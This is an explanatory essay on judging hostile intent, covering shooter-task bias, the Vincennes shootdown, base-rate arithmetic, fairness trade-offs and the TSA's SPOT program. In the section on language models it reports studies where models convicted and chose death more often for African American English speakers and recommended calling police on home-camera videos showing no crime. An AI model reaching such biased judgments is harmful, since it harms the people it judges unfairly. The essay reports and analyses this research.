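The evidence on working officers is mixed. Stelter and colleagues list studies that found bias only in the early rounds, no bias, or bias in the opposite direction. In a realistic simulator, James, James and Vila (2016) found that officers took longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones and were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed White ones. Police Magazine's *Research Shows Officers Hesitating to Use Deadly Force When Necessary* (2015) presents a similar result as overcompensation by officers who fear a backlash. Officers may fear a backlash more than usual when they know researchers are watching, so it is hard to tell how far this hesitation carries over to real encounters.

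Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019), in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which untrained civilians accumulated evidence faster when the target was Black and trained officers did not. When the researchers gave people information beforehand, as a police dispatcher would, the racial bias disappeared. Such information can also cause errors. Johnson and Cesario discuss the death of Tamir Rice, a Black 12-year-old who was playing with an airsoft pistol when an officer arrived and shot him within seconds. They suggest that what the officer had heard about a gun may have affected the decision independently of race.

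*Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* (Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson and Gagnon, 2025) reports the largest simulator experiment among these studies, in which 659 Milwaukee officers used realistic handguns to respond to video scenes. Officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed White ones, but only when the suspects did not behave antagonistically. Here too, the bias came from how officers interpreted the evidence rather than from an initial leaning toward shooting.

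The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack discusses this experiment in *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025), a Replication Index blog post he wrote with ChatGPT. He estimates that the risk for unarmed, non-threatening Black suspects is about 1.5 times that for White ones, but the margin of error runs from roughly 1.0 (no difference) to 2.0, so the size of the bias is very uncertain. He also objects that the team collected these data in 2017, two years before Johnson and Cesario published papers that played down racial disparities in real police shootings, one of which they later retracted. This objection concerns what the researchers left out and does not undermine the new experiment.

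Studies of real police shootings have reached different conclusions about racial bias. James and colleagues cite an analysis of Philadelphia police shootings in which officers who shot unarmed Black people were more likely to have misperceived a threat than officers who shot unarmed people of other races. They also cite studies in which a suspect's race made little difference after researchers adjusted for local violent crime and the seriousness of the offense. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare shootings with. Adjusting for crime makes sense if crime figures reflect how often officers meet armed suspects, but it can hide bias if those figures depend on whom the police chose to stop.

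The laboratory task also differs from police work in ways that could make the bias look larger or smaller than it is. Half of the men in the game are armed. *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias* reports an experiment in which racial bias generally grew when fewer targets had guns, while false alarms generally fell. The game is also a weak basis for judging individuals. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025), in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures*, note that earlier research found poor agreement between the shooter task and two other common laboratory measures of racial stereotypes. A police force that screened recruits with one of these measures might reject different people than if it had used another. On average, people under time pressure see weapons more readily in the hands of Black and Arab men, but these experiments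 do not show how often this leads to deaths.

### Expecting hostility

Hostile attribution bias is the tendency to read an ambiguous act as deliberately hostile. For example, a driver who gets cut off in traffic may assume that the other driver was attacking them rather than being careless. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most widely used tests for this bias. The questionnaire contains 15 short stories about unpleasant events, five of them deliberate, five accidental and five ambiguous. In one, respondents imagine walking past a group of teenagers and hearing them laugh. They rate how intentional the act was, how angry it would make them and how much they would blame the other person, then write why the person did it and how they would respond. Trained raters score the written answers for hostility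 and aggression.

Scores on the questionnaire can differ between groups of people. Lyu and colleagues used answers from 85 adults with traumatic brain injury and 85 without. In the half of the participants held out for testing, human raters gave answers about the ambiguous stories an average hostility score of 1.97 in the injured group and 1.69 in the other. For the deliberate stories, the scores were 2.42 and 2.35, too close to count as a difference. Most people agree about plainly hostile acts, so a test made only of clear cases would miss this bias.

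The questionnaire has no ground truth for its ambiguous stories because the characters, such as the teenagers who laugh, are fictional. It can show that one person sees more hostility than another, but not which of them is right. Norms also differ between countries. Lyu and colleagues cite research in which American participants saw more hostility in acquaintances and strangers, while Japanese participants saw more in new co-workers.

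Expecting hostility can also change how trained people report what they observe. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew knew that Iranian F-14 fighters might be flying from Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. An operator briefly picked up a military identification code, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground there. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Crew members then wrongly reported that it was descending toward them, and the captain fired about seven minutes after it had taken off.

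The Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed the aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned airway and transmitting a civilian code. The inquiry concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. It called the pattern "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the crew had decided that an F-14 was attacking, they fitted later information to that belief.

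The warnings about F-14s gave the *Vincennes* crew a reason to expect a hostile aircraft. That expectation alone would still have left them a correct altitude to weigh against it, but they misreported the altitude too. The equipment's design may have contributed, since the ship's large shared screens did not show altitude and the inquiry recommended adding it. A test of the radar would have found nothing wrong. To find the error, testers would have had to run the crew and the equipment together and compare what people reported with what the system recorded.

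### What a model learns from its raters

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google's Flan-T5-Large, to spare researchers the work of scoring the questionnaire by hand. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples, in this case half of the participants' written answers with the scores that two trained raters had given. The models then scored the other half.

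The fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo's hostility scores correlated at 0.93 with the average of the two raters' scores, while the raters' scores correlated at about 0.87 with each other. Averaging reduces the effect of each rater's random error, so the average is easier to match than either rater's scores alone. The model had also trained on the same raters' scores. Its higher correlation therefore does not mean that it understood hostility better than the raters did.

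Agreement was about 0.10 lower overall on answers from 144 students that different raters scored. The drop was largest for the aggression of people's planned responses to ambiguous stories, which are the hardest cases for judging intent. There the model's correlation with the raters was 0.54, compared with 0.92 for deliberate stories. Lyu and colleagues point out that the human raters also agreed less on the ambiguous stories, and suggest that the stories caused the drop rather than the model. That explains part of the drop, but the raters' agreement with each other fell only from 0.94 to 0.78.

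These models score what people write about hostility and do not decide whether anyone is dangerous. But a company that trains an intent-recognition system on human judgments of "suspicious" clips uses the same method and also ends up with a copy of its raters. Having several people label each clip removes random errors but leaves the errors they share. If a company had used Correll and colleagues' players to label the pictures by majority vote, the unarmed Black man whom over 90 percent of them shot would have gone into the training data as armed. Any test that used the same labels would then count a model's repetition of that mistake as correct. The company could check what the man in the picture was holding, but it often has nothing to check a judgment of intent against.

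Language models can also pick up associations from ordinary text, without any raters. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which language models read texts in African American English or standard American English, then made decisions about the writer. The texts had nothing to do with crime. When asked to convict or acquit, the models convicted 69 percent of the time for speakers of African American English and 62 percent for speakers of standard English. When asked to choose between life in prison and death for a murderer, they chose death 28 percent of the time for speakers of African American English and 23 percent for speakers of standard English.

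Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, came closer to a real use. They showed GPT-4, Gemini and Claude videos from home security cameras and asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. About 39 percent of the videos showed a crime. The models almost never said that one was happening, yet they recommended calling the police for 20 to 45 percent of the videos. The skin tone of the people on screen made no significant difference, but some models recommended calling the police less often when the video came from a mostly White neighborhood. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results show that such errors can occur but not how large they are in late-2026 systems.

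### The matched-pair test

Hofmann and colleagues' experiment is a matched-pair test. The tester prepares two versions of each case that show the same behavior but differ in one attribute, such as skin color, dress or dialect, and compares the system's answers. For a camera system, the tester could take a clip of the man pacing at the station and change only his skin color.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs. The system flags both versions in 60 pairs, neither in 900, only the Black version in 30, and only the White version in 10. The flag rates are 9 percent for the Black versions and 7 percent for the White versions, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Only the 40 pairs with different answers provide evidence about the effect of race. If race made no difference, those pairs would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about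 0.2 percent of the time.

This test works even when nobody knows what the man intended. His intent is the same in both versions, so a system that gives different answers has made at least one mistake. Matched pairs are therefore one of the few ways to prove that an intent-recognition system makes errors when ground truth is missing.

Passing the test proves much less. A system that flags everyone passes, and so does one that flags people at random but always treats the two versions of a case alike. The test also covers only the attribute the tester thought to change. In the security-camera study, a test that varied only skin tone might have found no difference, because the difference came from the neighborhood. Race is correlated with address, clothing, speech and the company people keep, and software can respond to any of these.

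Good pairs, which differ only in the attribute being tested, are also hard to make. An image editor may leave traces around an altered face, and a translation between dialects may change a sentence's tone as well as its grammar. To check whether the editing affects the results, the tester can add pairs that are edited just as heavily but keep the attribute the same. If the system's answers differ about as often in those pairs, the editing is probably the cause. Some changes also alter the evidence of intent. A heavy coat is ordinary in January and odd in July, so a system that treats a man differently because of his coat is not necessarily biased. The tester has to decide beforehand which attributes should never affect the judgment.

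### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Matched pairs compare two versions of the same person, but a buyer also needs to know how a system treats whole groups. Two natural requirements are equal false-alarm rates, so that harmless people in each group are equally likely to be flagged, and equal precision, so that the same share of alarms is correct in each group. When the base rate of hostility differs between groups, an imperfect system generally cannot meet both requirements without missing a larger share of hostile people in one group than in the other.

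The reason is arithmetic. If *p* is a group's base rate, the hits make up a share *p* × hit rate of all the cases, and the false alarms make up (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of correct alarms for each false one:

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [hit rate / false-alarm rate]

If two groups have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate but different base rates, only the first bracket differs between them, so their precision must differ too.

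In a hypothetical case, a threat assessment team receives 1,000 referrals from each of two groups, and 100 people in group A and 200 in group B are truly hostile. A system with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent produces 80 hits and 90 false alarms in group A, a precision of 47 percent. In group B it produces 160 hits and 80 false alarms, a precision of 67 percent. To lower group B's precision to 47 percent while keeping its hit rate at 80 percent, the team would have to accept 180 false alarms there. Harmless people in group B would then face a false-alarm rate of 22.5 percent, more than twice that in group A.

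Alexandra Chouldechova set out this result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), after a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of White defendants as higher risk. The company behind the program replied, also accurately, that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

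No formula determines which demand should come first. A guard who acts on alarms has reason to care about precision, and a harmless traveler about the false-alarm rate. For judgments of intent, there is also a practical reason to start with the false-alarm rate, which is easier to estimate where attacks are rare. Almost everyone who walks through a station is harmless, so the share of a group that the system flags is very close to that group's false-alarm rate. Calculating precision requires knowing which flagged people were truly hostile, and arrest records may be skewed because the police search some groups more often.

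## Why are most alarms false when attacks are rare?

Suppose a rail network runs an intent-recognition system on the 10 million people who use its stations, and 100 of them mean to attack someone. The system flags 90 percent of the attackers and 1 percent of everyone else. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones, because the other 9,999,900 people are harmless. Only about one alarm in 1,100 concerns an attacker, even though the system correctly clears 99 percent of harmless people.

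For any system with a base rate of *p*, the same counting gives

precision = (*p* × hit rate) / [*p* × hit rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate]

This is Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in light of evidence. The fairness calculation in the last section used its odds form, in which an alarm multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, hit rate / false-alarm rate. The ratio is 90 for the rail system, so an alarm raises the probability that someone is an attacker about 90-fold. Since that probability started at 1 in 100,000, the person is still almost certainly harmless.

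For half of its alarms to be correct, the system could raise only 90 false ones, or about 9 per million harmless people. That is roughly 1,100 times fewer than it raises now, and confirming such a rate would take hundreds of thousands of harmless test cases. Catching more attackers would hardly help, because even if the system caught every attacker, only one alarm in 1,001 would be correct at its current false-alarm rate.

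The rail system already has a sensitivity (d′) of 3.6, and it would need 5.6 to keep its hit rate at the lower false-alarm rate. The people who watched the Nottingham crime clips had a d′ of about 1. With sensitivity that low, a judge could reach a precision of one half only by setting the threshold so high that it would almost never raise an alarm. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same limit for mass screening in general, where raising the threshold removes false alarms but eventually removes nearly all alarms.

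### From psychological tests to intrusion detection

Psychologists studied this problem before computer scientists did. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a clinical test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. The rail system fails this standard because it classifies 99 percent of passengers correctly, while a guard who assumed that everyone was harmless would be right about 99.999 percent of them. But the standard counts every error equally, and most people would consider a missed stabbing much worse than an unnecessary question to a passenger.

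Stefan Axelsson applied the argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless events. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2 percent of its alarms would be genuine. In the published tests he reviewed, several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though the best came close to the target.

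Axelsson also noted that these figures depend on what counts as one case. If the rail system judged every commuter once a day for 250 working days a year and its errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent a day would flag 92 percent of harmless commuters at least once. Real errors tend to fall on the same people repeatedly, so fewer commuters would be flagged, but some would be flagged many times. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the seller states whether it applies to a person, a journey or a minute of video.

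Violence is less rare among people awaiting trial than among rail passengers, but the same problem arises. Pollanen (2026) calculated in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* that if 3 percent of released defendants are rearrested for a violent felony, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Existing tools reach about 2 to 6. Rescaling their scores to match observed frequencies does not help, because the same people stay at the top of the list.

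The likelihood ratio also falls when the warning signs are common among harmless people. In Pollanen's example, two groups have the same 3 percent base rate, but the police watch one more closely, so its harmless members have more arrests and other risk factors on file. The same rule is correct for 64 percent of the people it flags in the less-policed group and 11 percent in the more-policed group.

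### How a good test result hides the false alarms

On a balanced test of 100 attackers and 100 harmless people, the rail system would classify 94.5 percent of cases correctly, and 90 of its 91 alarms would be right. A buyer who saw only that result would have no reason to expect the 100,000 false alarms. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases. The classifier is right 60 percent of the time whether half or a quarter of the cases are positive, but its precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33.

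Many evaluations report the area under the ROC curve instead. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen hostile case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The area does not change when attacks become rarer, because the hit rate is calculated only from hostile cases and the false-alarm rate only from harmless ones. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the rail system's area is about 0.995.

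Security researchers still test detectors on data in which attacks are common. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. Where a test set mixed attacks with normal activity, attacks made up between 16 and 86 percent of the cases. They then built their own detector, which had an ROC area of 0.879, and calculated that at a 2 percent attack rate its precision would be 7.6 percent, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

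A tester can calculate precision for any base rate, whatever the share of attacks in the test set, by measuring the hit rate on hostile cases and the false-alarm rate on harmless ones, then applying Bayes' rule. Since nobody knows the real base rate exactly, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates. The harmless test cases still have to resemble those the system will encounter. When Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of harmless sessions that look like attacks, the same detector's precision ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 percent.

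A precision-recall curve shows the false alarms more directly. It plots precision against the hit rate, also called recall. A system that guesses at random has a precision equal to the base rate, which is 0.5 on a balanced test and 0.00001 in the rail example.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim, which they found in 424 papers, that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure than the area under the ROC curve when one outcome is rare. The precision-recall area gives more weight to improvements among the highest-scoring cases, which suits a user who can follow up only a few alarms. They recommend the ROC area if misses are the main worry. In their simulations, choosing models by precision-recall area also favored the group with the higher base rate at the other group's expense. Their argument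 is about choosing between models, but a buyer who wants to know how many alarms will be false needs the precision at the threshold the system will use.

### Where should the threshold be?

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on what each error costs. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *q* the probability that a particular person is hostile, given the evidence. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *q* × *M*. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

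*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should flag anyone whose chance of being hostile exceeds 1 percent. The harm counted for a miss should include only what an alarm could have prevented.

Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the evidence. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio of one person's evidence, meaning how many times more common that exact amount of evidence is among hostile people than among harmless ones. The system should raise the alarm when

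*L* > (*F* / *M*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Call the right-hand side *B*. In the bell-curve model, *L* is the height of the hostile curve divided by the height of the harmless curve, which equals e^(d′*x* − d′²/2) for an amount of evidence *x*. Setting this equal to *B* and solving for *x* gives the best threshold:

threshold = d′/2 + ln(*B*) / d′

The table applies this to the rail network, with 100 attackers among 10 million people and a d′ of 3.6.

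| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Attackers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 45 | 1,000 | 1 in 23 |
| 10,000 times | 88 | 73,500 | 1 in 840 |
| 1,000,000 times | 99 | 1.2 million | 1 in 12,400 |

Each row shows the best policy for its weighting of misses against false alarms, and most alarms are false in all of them. Low precision alone therefore does not prove that someone set the threshold badly. But a threshold copied from a balanced test would be far too low. If half the passengers were attackers and a miss counted 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold would flag 78 percent of harmless passengers.

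How much the alarm helps depends on its sensitivity. With the costs in the middle row, the system with a d′ of 3.6 cuts the total cost of errors by 80 percent compared with having no alarm. A judge with a d′ of 1, using its own best threshold, would flag about 4 attackers and 25,000 harmless people and cut that total by about 1 percent.

The formula does not determine how many unnecessary searches are as bad as one stabbing. The operator who chooses the threshold gets the blame for a missed attack, while passengers bear most of the harm from false alarms, so the operator has a reason to set the threshold too low.

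### Adding another check

A second check can greatly raise precision if it adds new evidence. Suppose everyone the rail system flags goes through another check that also catches 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless people, and that its errors are independent of the first check's. It flags 81 attackers and about 1,000 harmless people, so one alarm in 13 is now correct. A third such check would leave 73 attackers and 10 harmless people, a precision of 88 percent. However, 27 attackers would get through, because each check misses some.

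Two checks that rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. If the man pacing near the entrance scored high because his hand was inside his coat, a second program that watches the same video will probably score him high too. If the second program flags half of the first system's false alarms and 95 percent of its correct ones, about 86 attackers and 50,000 harmless people remain flagged, and one alarm in about 590 is correct. A tester has to measure the second program's false-alarm rate on the people the first system flagged by mistake, because its rate on ordinary passengers might be only 1 percent.

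A guard who asks the man whether he needs help gets evidence that was not in the video. Waiting can also add evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is costly, or ignoring them all, which is useless. At a station, though, the attack may happen during the wait.

Checking fewer people can also raise precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. If the rail system watched only a place where one visitor in 1,000 was an attacker, about one alarm in 12 would be correct, but the system would miss every attack elsewhere.

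### People miss rare targets

In many systems a person makes the second check, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported this in 2005, and psychologists now call it the low-prevalence effect. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in a simulated baggage search rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

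The effect also occurs among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancers made up about 1 percent of the images. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The two settings differed in more than the proportion of cancers, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

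*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals were no less affected than novices. The smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which suggests that the average shift is somewhat exaggerated.

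Some misses may come from inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of displays, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

A reviewer of the rail system's alarms would see one attacker in about 1,100 cases, making attackers rarer than cancer was in the clinic. If reviewers missed 30 percent of the attackers, as the radiologists did with the inserted cancers, they would stop 63 of the 90 the software had found. With the 12 percent miss rate from the laboratory session, they would stop 79. A test in which half the alarms are real would therefore tend to overstate how well reviewers would do at work.

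Judgments of intent may also drift the other way, so that a reviewer who rarely sees a real attacker starts to count milder behavior as hostile. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues discuss, people who sorted cases one at a time without learning whether they were right tended to widen a category as it became rarer. *When experience does not promote expertise* mentions threatening facial expressions as one such category. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, rarity made people more cautious about reporting disease when they got feedback. Without feedback, the shift was slightly in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. Security staff seldom get feedback, because nobody knows what most flagged people intended.

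Mixing test cases with known answers into reviewers' work can help a little. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added searches with known targets and told people afterwards whether they had been right. People missed fewer rare targets, but the improvement was mainly for the kind of target used in the added searches. So reviewers who practice on staged knife attacks may get no better at noticing someone who plans to push a stranger onto the tracks.

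### When is a mostly wrong alarm worth having?

The rail system's alarm may still be worth using even though most of its alerts are false. If a guard needs 30 seconds to look at each flagged person, the guards spend about nine hours for every attacker the system flags, which is a short time to spend preventing a stabbing. Nine hours of watching passengers at random would almost never turn up an attacker. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes the same point about fraud, where more false alarms are acceptable if the response is a phone call before a large transfer than if it is blocking routine calls.

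This argument is sound as long as the check is quick, harmless and able to tell attackers from other people. A glance can reveal a knife in someone's hand, but it would miss a calm attacker whose knife is hidden, and the nine hours would then achieve very little.

Checks that take a guard little effort may still be unpleasant for the passenger, especially if the system keeps picking out the same people. Staff who see hundreds of false alarms may also stop looking properly. Drawing on research in industrial control rooms, Axelsson expected most operators to lose faith in a detector long before 99.9 percent of its alarms were false, and thought half would be enough. He repeats old security advice that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

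A low-precision alarm quickly becomes harder to justify as the response becomes more severe. Pollanen counts how many people a court would have to detain to prevent one violent offense. With a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3 percent, the number is nine, assuming that detention prevents the offense. Detaining eight people who would have harmed nobody is a serious matter, even though that flag is more than 100 times as precise as the rail system's. Each response needs its own threshold because the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If one alarm in 1,100 is correct, that may be good enough for a guard to walk over and say hello, but it is nowhere near good enough for an arrest.

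## Where can a test get its correct answers?

The calculations for the rail network assumed that exactly 100 of its 10 million passengers meant to attack someone. Operators of real networks don't know how many of their passengers intend an attack, or which ones. This kind of ground truth is scarce for hostile intent.

Suppose a guard asks the man pacing at the station entrance whether he needs help, and the man goes home. He may never have planned an attack, or he may have given up his plan because someone noticed him. If the guard prevented a stabbing, the event that would have proved the guard right never happened. Crime figures would be the same at a station whose guards turn back every attacker as at a station that no attacker visits.

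Intent can also change without anyone stepping in. A man who arrives at six o'clock meaning to hurt someone may lose his nerve by ten past, so a correct label must identify both the person and the time.

### What each kind of label gets wrong

| Source of the label | What it records | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks | Someone acted on a hostile plan | Leaves out people who gave up or whom someone stopped |
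| Confessions and convictions | What a suspect admitted or a court found proved | Leaves out people nobody caught; some confessions are false |
| Arrests | An officer had grounds to detain someone | Often concern something else; depend on whom the police checked |
| Expert ratings | What trained people believe | Repeat any error the experts share |
| Acted scenes | What a director told an actor to do | The actor has no plan and little to fear |
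| Simulations | The intent a programmer assigned | The "attackers" move as the programmer imagines they would |

The labels a tester can be surest of tend to be the least relevant. In a staged test, the director knows which actor has the fake gun, but that actor is not about to shoot anyone. Completed stabbings provide some of the most relevant evidence, but they are rare and involve only attackers whom nobody stopped.

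Arrests are plentiful, so they are a common proxy label, a recorded fact that stands in for the unknown ground truth. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains two ways they mislead when the decision under test also affects the outcome. The decision may change what the person does next, and it may determine whether anyone records an outcome at all. The US government ran into both problems, and several others, when it tried to validate a program for spotting dangerous airline passengers.

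### The airport program SPOT

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, or SPOT, in 2003. Officers worked in pairs, watched passengers in the checkpoint line for signs of stress, fear or deception, and gave points for each sign. They talked with and searched any passenger who reached a set total, which took 13 minutes on average. They called the police if the points passed a higher total or if they found something such as a forged document.

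The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), TSA had about 3,000 behavior detection officers at 176 airports by fiscal year 2012 and had spent about $900 million on their program, SPOT, since 2007. TSA had deployed SPOT nationwide before checking whether the behavioral signs worked.

TSA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, then paid a contractor for a validation study, published in April 2011. Officers at 43 airports screened 23,265 passengers picked by SPOT's rules and 71,589 who were supposed to be picked at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the measure. Including the random group was a good idea because it provided a baseline for what searches of ordinary passengers turn up. The study was much weaker in its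 choice of outcomes and in how officers carried it out.

The study counted a passenger as high-risk if officers found fraudulent documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if the police made an arrest. No outcome in the study was a terrorist attack or a plan for one. Someone who travels on a forged passport to find work has good reason to be nervous but may not intend any harm. GAO cites a 2008 report for the Defense Department in which JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, objected to treating success at catching drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as success at catching terrorists.

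The officers also knew which passengers had been selected at random, so they may have expected to find nothing and searched those passengers less carefully. A member of the study's advisory committee suggested having some officers select passengers and others search them without knowing why they had been selected.

The arrest measure also favored SPOT because the police met far more of the passengers it selected, and so had more chances to arrest them. If a passenger needed 4 points for a search and 6 for a call to the police (the real totals are not public), a passenger selected by SPOT would start the search with at least 4 points and need at most 2 more. A randomly selected passenger would start at or near zero. All the randomly selected passengers who ended up under arrest had forged documents or illegal items, while most of the SPOT arrests were for other things, such as outstanding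 warrants or public drunkenness.

Data collection was uneven as well. Twenty-four airports took part at first, and TSA added 18 more than seven months later because it was short of random cases. As a result, 61 percent of the random group passed through from July to September 2010, compared with 33 percent of the SPOT group. Summer travelers differ from winter ones, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect the season. At one airport, officers picked "random" passengers by calling out whatever number came to mind. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check data collection, and nine of those visits came in the last two months.

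GAO concluded that the study could not demonstrate SPOT's effectiveness, but this does not show that SPOT failed. It also reran the contractor's separate analysis of 41 behavioral signs, using all 247,630 referrals from 2006 to 2010. Eighteen signs were more common among high-risk passengers on at least one measure, and 20 were less common on at least one. GAO warned that the referral records were too unreliable to support either result.

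With no sound validation, TSA tracked the program by counting referrals and arrests. GAO's figures cover 49 airports over fiscal years 2011 and 2012.

| Stage | Passengers | Share of those searched |
|---|---|---|
| Officers searched and questioned them | about 61,000 | 100% |
| Officers called the police | about 8,700 | 14% |
| Police arrested them | 365 | 0.6% |

The database listed reasons for arrest such as drugs, undeclared currency and immigration status, but had no category for a planned attack, so the 0.6 percent is not SPOT's precision for attackers. It also does not prove that SPOT was useless, since almost any search for something so rare has low precision. The counts leave out misses, because nobody recorded what the unsearched passengers were carrying or planning. TSA passed on 50 to 60 referrals for investigation of possible terrorist links, but seldom, if ever, learned how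 those investigations ended.

The department rejected GAO's recommendation to limit the program's funding. It argued that laboratory studies of lie detection, in which people do little better than chance, are unlike a real airport, and that unpublished research supported the program. GAO replied that it had reviewed the department's own literature reviews, including a classified one. The objection to laboratory studies is reasonable, but it is a reason to run a better airport test, not to assume that one would succeed. The department also said that SPOT looked for fear and stress, not terrorists. If so, the right test would have measured how well officers recognize frightened people. But TSA's strategic plan required the work to be dedicated to finding people "with the intent to do harm."

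A small 2010 study of a similar program in another country shows how much the comparison group matters. Passengers picked for their behavior were more likely than random passengers to be sent on for further questions. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers who matched them in physical appearance, and the researchers attributed the first result largely to profiling.

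In 2015, Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency submitted evidence. TSA cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and eventually gave GAO 178 sources to support it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. It found valid evidence in only three sources, which supported eight of the 36 signs. TSA ended the stand-alone program in fiscal year 2017 and moved its officers into ordinary screening.

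### Labels only for the people someone stopped

SPOT officers learned what was in the bags they searched but not what was in the others. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because correct answers are known only for the cases someone chose to act on.

Suppose there are 1,000 encounters at a station, 100 of them with hostile people. Guards stop 200 people, 60 of whom are hostile, and we assume for now that a stop always reveals whether someone is hostile. Of the 40 hostile people the guards don't stop, 10 are identified later, for example because they attack someone. The other 30 give up or commit crimes that nobody solves.

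| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 60 | 140 |
| Not stopped, came to light later | 10 | 0 |
| Not stopped, never came to light | 30 | 760 |

The station's records contain 70 hostile people, and the guards stopped 60 of them, so the apparent hit rate is 60/70, or 86 percent. The true hit rate is 60 percent, because there were 100 hostile people in total. The incomplete records don't affect precision, which is 60/200, or 30 percent, because the guards checked all 200 people they stopped.

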